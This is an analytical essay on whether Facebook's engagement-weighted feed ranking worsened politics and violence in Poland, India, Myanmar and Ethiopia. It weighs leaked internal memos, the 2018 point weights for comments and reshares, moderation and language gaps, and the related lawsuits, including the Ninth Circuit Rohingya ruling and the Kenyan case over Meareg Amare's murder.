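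If a feed seems to have worsened a country's politics, there are at least four possible explanations, and several can be true at once. The ranking model may have learned from foreigners' behaviour. Managers in California may have chosen a ranking objective that rewards the wrong reactions. The company may have had too few moderators, or no working software, for the local languages. Or politicians and militias might have acted the same way without Facebook.

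The leaked records are a selection. Haugen chose what to copy, most journalists saw redacted versions, and reporters quoted what they found newsworthy. Many of the memos came from teams whose job was to find problems. According to Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, the documents have been in a public online archive since October 2023, so outsiders can now check the quotations. The press reports on the memos discussed here do not break down the ranking model's training data by country, so they cannot show whether foreign data had an effect.

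### Thirty points for a comment

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and managers feared that people would eventually leave. In January 2018, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour exchanges with friends and family. Employees called the new goal "meaningful social interactions" and measured it in points, as Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported:

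| Reaction to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Suppose a party can post either a photograph of a new school or an attack on its opponents. The model predicts that 10 per cent of readers will like the photograph and 0.2 per cent will comment on it, while 4 per cent will like the attack and 1 per cent will comment. With a like worth 1 point and a comment worth 30, the photograph scores 0.10 + 0.002 × 30 = 0.16 and the attack scores 0.04 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.34. If a comment counted the same as a like, the photograph would score higher, at 0.102 to 0.050. The attack scores higher once a comment is worth more than 7.5 likes. Changing the weight of a comment can therefore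 reverse the ranking without changing the predictions, which could come entirely from local readers' records.

Facebook built the first version of the formula in just over a month, according to CNN, and someone at the company asked in an internal note how anyone could set the weights rigorously in that time. A spokeswoman told CNN that the change was based on significant research, that Facebook had tested various versions, and that it was not a "sea change" because the old ranking had also counted likes, comments and shares.

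One of the first complaints came from Jonah Peretti, the head of the American publisher BuzzFeed, who wrote to Facebook in autumn 2018 that the most divisive posts on the platform were doing best. One BuzzFeed list about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook counted all of those comments as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in complaining. Because its example involved an American publisher, foreign training data is unlikely to have caused the problem it described.

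The best evidence against the formula comes from Facebook's own tests. One part of the formula raised a post's rank if the model predicted that it would keep drawing comments and shares as it spread from user to user. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. A manager then proposed extending the change to other subjects. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it significantly reduced engagement.

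### What Polish parties told Facebook

In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what European politicians had told them about the new ranking. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80 per cent negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policies to do better on Facebook, which would affect voters who never use the platform.

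The report did not name the Polish party, and parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their own conduct. Stars and Stripes (2021), in an article from The Washington Post, compared the complaints with an analysis of the parties' public posts by Dominik Batorski, founder of a social media analytics firm. He found that a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before 2018, but that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared afterward.

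But Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost power, three years before the new formula. The main page of the other, the governing Law and Justice party, became more positive after 2018. Batorski could study only official pages, and Law and Justice kept its attacks on LGBT "ideology" off its main account. The unnamed party may also have been a smaller one. His figures support the claim that Facebook rewarded negative posts, but not that every party responded by writing more of them.

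Confederation, a far-right party formed in late 2018, did not complain about the ranking. The head of its social media team called it a "hate algorithm" and said the party was good with emotional messages. Confederation had 664,000 followers, more than any other Polish party, although it had won only 7 per cent of the vote. Its supporters were also younger and more active online than those of most other parties, which could account for part of its success.

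Polish politics was bitterly divided before 2018, and Civic Platform's early change of tone suggests that local rivalry mattered. More moderators would have made little difference, because most attacks on a political opponent break no rule. Foreign training data is also a poor explanation, because a model trained on foreigners' data would do harm by misjudging what Poles react to, whereas the parties complained that attacks did attract reactions. The ranking objective fits the complaints best, especially as parties in several countries made similar ones.

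A similar effect may have occurred in the United States. Outside researchers found that total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The timing fits the new ranking, but the researchers said the cause was hard to establish.

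Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that if the platform were the main cause of polarisation, polarisation would be rising wherever Facebook is popular. The accusation in the memos was narrower and concerned the kind of post the formula rewarded. The company accepted part of the criticism. It gradually cut the weight of the angry emoji from five points to zero by October 2020, and in 2021 it began testing a lower weight for predicted comments and shares on political posts.

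### Three weeks as a new user in India

Frenkel and Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook grapples with Indian hate army* that a Facebook researcher opened an account on 4 February 2019 to simulate a new user's experience in India. For three weeks, she manually followed every suggestion to join a group, watch a video or visit a page.

Ten days after the researcher opened the account, a suicide bomber killed more than 40 Indian soldiers in Kashmir, and India and Pakistan came close to war. The recommended groups, some of which had looked harmless, filled with rumours, anti-Muslim posts and pictures of corpses. A group called "Laughing and things that make you laugh" shared a claim that a bomb had killed 300 terrorists in Pakistan, according to BusinessWorld's *In just 21 days, Facebook led new user to gore, fake news*. Facebook's own "Popular Across Facebook" feature showed unverified posts about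 Indian air strikes, including one that passed off a video game image as a napalm bomb. The researcher wrote that she had seen more images of dead people in those three weeks than in her entire life.

Saaliq and Pathi (2021) report in *Facebook has struggled to curb divisive content in India* that she concluded Facebook had "blind spots", particularly in local-language content, and hoped for a discussion of how to protect users who "differ significantly" from the typical American user. She acknowledged that the three weeks were not typical but argued that they showed how such content "could totally take over" during a crisis. Colleagues added that the groups' administrators let members post whatever they liked. Facebook said that the test had led to more rigorous analysis and to changes in its recommendations.

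The remark about American users comes closer than anything else in these memos to describing a value mismatch, but it is about safeguards designed with Americans in mind, not a model trained on Americans' clicks. The posts came from Indian groups with tens of thousands of members, so a model trained only on Indians' behaviour might well have suggested the same groups.

The recommender's effect is also hard to separate from that of the war scare, because there was no second account from a quieter month for comparison. Nor does one account that accepts every suggestion represent Indian users. The experiment does show that Facebook's suggestions alone could lead a new user to such groups, even if the war scare explains much of what their members posted.

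Organised political actors added to the problem. Frenkel and Alba cite internal reports of fake accounts linked to both the ruling party and the opposition, and of one fake account whose posts had more than 30 million views. Facebook also exempted some politicians from fact-checking and hesitated to classify the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, a powerful Hindu nationalist organisation, as dangerous because of "political sensitivities". None of the four explanations fully accounts for these last two decisions, in which Facebook could have acted but chose not to.

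Shortly before the test, Facebook employees spoke to dozens of Indian users. One of the users' main requests, which engagement records alone would not have revealed, was for action against misinformation that could cause real harm, especially about politics and religion.

Facebook's internal documents are not all consistent with one another. KEYT, a Californian television station, reported that Facebook's efforts around the 2019 Indian election appeared to have largely succeeded. Frenkel and Alba describe an internal case study that was similarly optimistic but did not mention the fake accounts. A reader who saw only one of these memos could be badly misled.

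### How Facebook divided its work on misinformation

According to one of the leaked documents, Facebook gave the United States 87 per cent of its global budget for time spent classifying misinformation and the rest of the world 13 per cent. North Americans made up about 10 per cent of its daily users. If all of them had lived in the United States, Facebook would have budgeted about 60 times as much per user there as elsewhere (87/10 against 13/90).

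Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said the figures were incomplete because they left out the company's outside fact-checkers, most of whom work in other countries. Counting them could narrow the gap, but equal spending per user would have required them to do nearly eight times as much work as the entire budget paid for. Equal spending may not be the right target, because the amount of misinformation and the cost of checking it vary between countries.

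The documents on India describe a similar shortage of language tools. Facebook had trained its automatic systems in five of the country's 22 official languages and had human reviewers for some others. Even in Hindi and Bengali, it had too little data to police posts adequately, and a report from March 2021 found that much of the content attacking Muslims was "never flagged or actioned". Facebook replied that it had invested heavily in detecting hate speech in both languages and that users were seeing half as much hate speech as before. That decline was measured globally, so it could have happened without any improvement in Bengali.

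Meta had no Hebrew classifier, which left incitement in Hebrew in place. Missing classifiers like this are a training data problem that leaves abuse of a minority online, a separate problem from ranking shaped by another population's data.

### Myanmar before the new formula

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. According to The Diplomat's *US Court Dismisses Rohingya Hate Speech Lawsuit Against Meta* (2026), soldiers and vigilantes burned villages, shot civilians and drove an estimated 740,000 people into Bangladesh, and United Nations investigators later said the campaign showed "genocidal intent". These events came before Facebook's new formula of 2018, so its points for comments and reshares cannot explain them.

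Two Rohingya women sued Meta over an earlier ranking system, which Facebook introduced in 2009. The federal appeals court ruling in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) sets out their allegations. Facebook arranged for phones sold in Myanmar to come with its app preinstalled, and tens of millions of people gained access. The plaintiffs claim that people could post in Burmese but the tool for reporting posts was only in English, and that Facebook had too few competent moderators. They also claim that the ranking promoted hateful posts because people reacted to them, and that the likes and comments encouraged the people who wrote them to write more.

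The court illustrated the argument with two posts by the same person, a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry and a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story draws angry comments and shares, so more people see it, and its author learns to post conspiracies instead of recipes. Under the plaintiffs' theory, Facebook's algorithm might be the same everywhere, and they attributed its effects in Myanmar to people's inexperience in judging what they read online. Their case rests on a common ranking objective and missing safeguards, and they did not allege that the system had learned from people in other countries.

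No court has tested these claims against evidence. On 28 April 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case under Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability as publishers of other people's posts. But all three judges wrote or joined separate opinions arguing that their court had stretched this immunity too far. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

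The Rohingya had faced discrimination and violence for decades before Facebook arrived, and the army had its own reasons to attack them. The ruling contains no evidence on how many more people took part in or tolerated the violence because of what they saw on Facebook. The allegation about the reporting tool is more specific and should be easy to check. If it is true, people who read only Burmese could see calls for violence but had no practical way to report them.

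### A professor's address in Ethiopia

War broke out in the Ethiopian region of Tigray in November 2020. In October 2021, Facebook posts accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, of links with the Tigray People's Liberation Front. The posts gave his home address, and one urged readers to "drink his blood", according to *Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'* (Goldberg, 2026). On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post, men followed him home and shot him dead.

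His son, Abrham Meareg, says that he repeatedly reported the posts and that Facebook replied eight days after the murder, agreeing that the posts broke its rules. If so, Facebook had a suitable rule but failed to apply it in time. Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports his lawsuit, says that Facebook had about 25 moderators for Ethiopia, who together spoke three of the country's 86 languages.

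Meta has said that it employs people with local knowledge and is developing its ability to catch harmful posts in Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages, including Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. It also points out that less than a tenth of Ethiopians use Facebook. Such low usage limits how far Facebook could have shaped national opinion, but a post that gives a man's address can lead to his death even if very few people read it.

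Local organisations had agreed to alert Facebook to dangerous posts. According to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), one of them told journalists that Facebook staff had responded to its reports by saying they were not "arbiters of truth". Citing an internal document, Gathimba also writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removals might have lowered its measure of meaningful interactions. If so, the ranking objective also weakened moderation, and hiring more moderators would not have been enough.

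The evidence that Facebook's ranking spread the posts about the professor is weaker. Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2024) reports the petitioners' claim that Facebook's recommendations promoted hateful and dangerous content during the war. But posts can also spread widely because people share them, and only Meta's records could show how many readers came through its recommendations. Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook was changing its ranking in Ethiopia and Myanmar by April 2020, so managers evidently saw a risk there. The formula used in Ethiopia in 2021 may therefore have differed from the one used elsewhere.

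Ethiopians wrote the posts and made them popular by reacting to them, so a model trained only on local data could have spread them just as widely. The war had also already set ethnic groups against each other, and the killers might have found the professor without Facebook. Abrham Meareg disputes this and says that the killers defended what they did by quoting what they had seen on Facebook. Facebook was also an unusually important source of news. In December 2021, Meta's Oversight Board cited experts who said that Ethiopian media carried little or no coverage of the areas affected by the conflict.

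### The case in Nairobi

Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court on 14 December 2022. His fellow petitioners are the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty legal adviser who says false accusations on Facebook have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia. They chose Kenya because a contractor in Nairobi was reviewing Facebook posts for the region at the time.

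Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered there, and that Facebook's terms of service require such disputes to be heard in American courts. The High Court rejected this in April 2025 and referred the case to the Chief Justice, who was to appoint a panel of judges, according to Amnesty International USA. Meta appealed, and the Court of Appeal had not ruled by mid-October 2026. On 12 November, the High Court was due to hear Meta's objections to the petitioners' new evidence. Almost four years after the petition, no court has held a trial on whether Facebook's ranking contributed to the murder.

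The petitioners want an apology, a fund for victims and enough moderators for the region. According to the Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder*, they also want Facebook to stop promoting viral hate and to demote incitement, starting with the emergency steps it took after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. These demands concern the ranking objective and moderation, and none would require Meta to retrain its model on Ethiopians' data.
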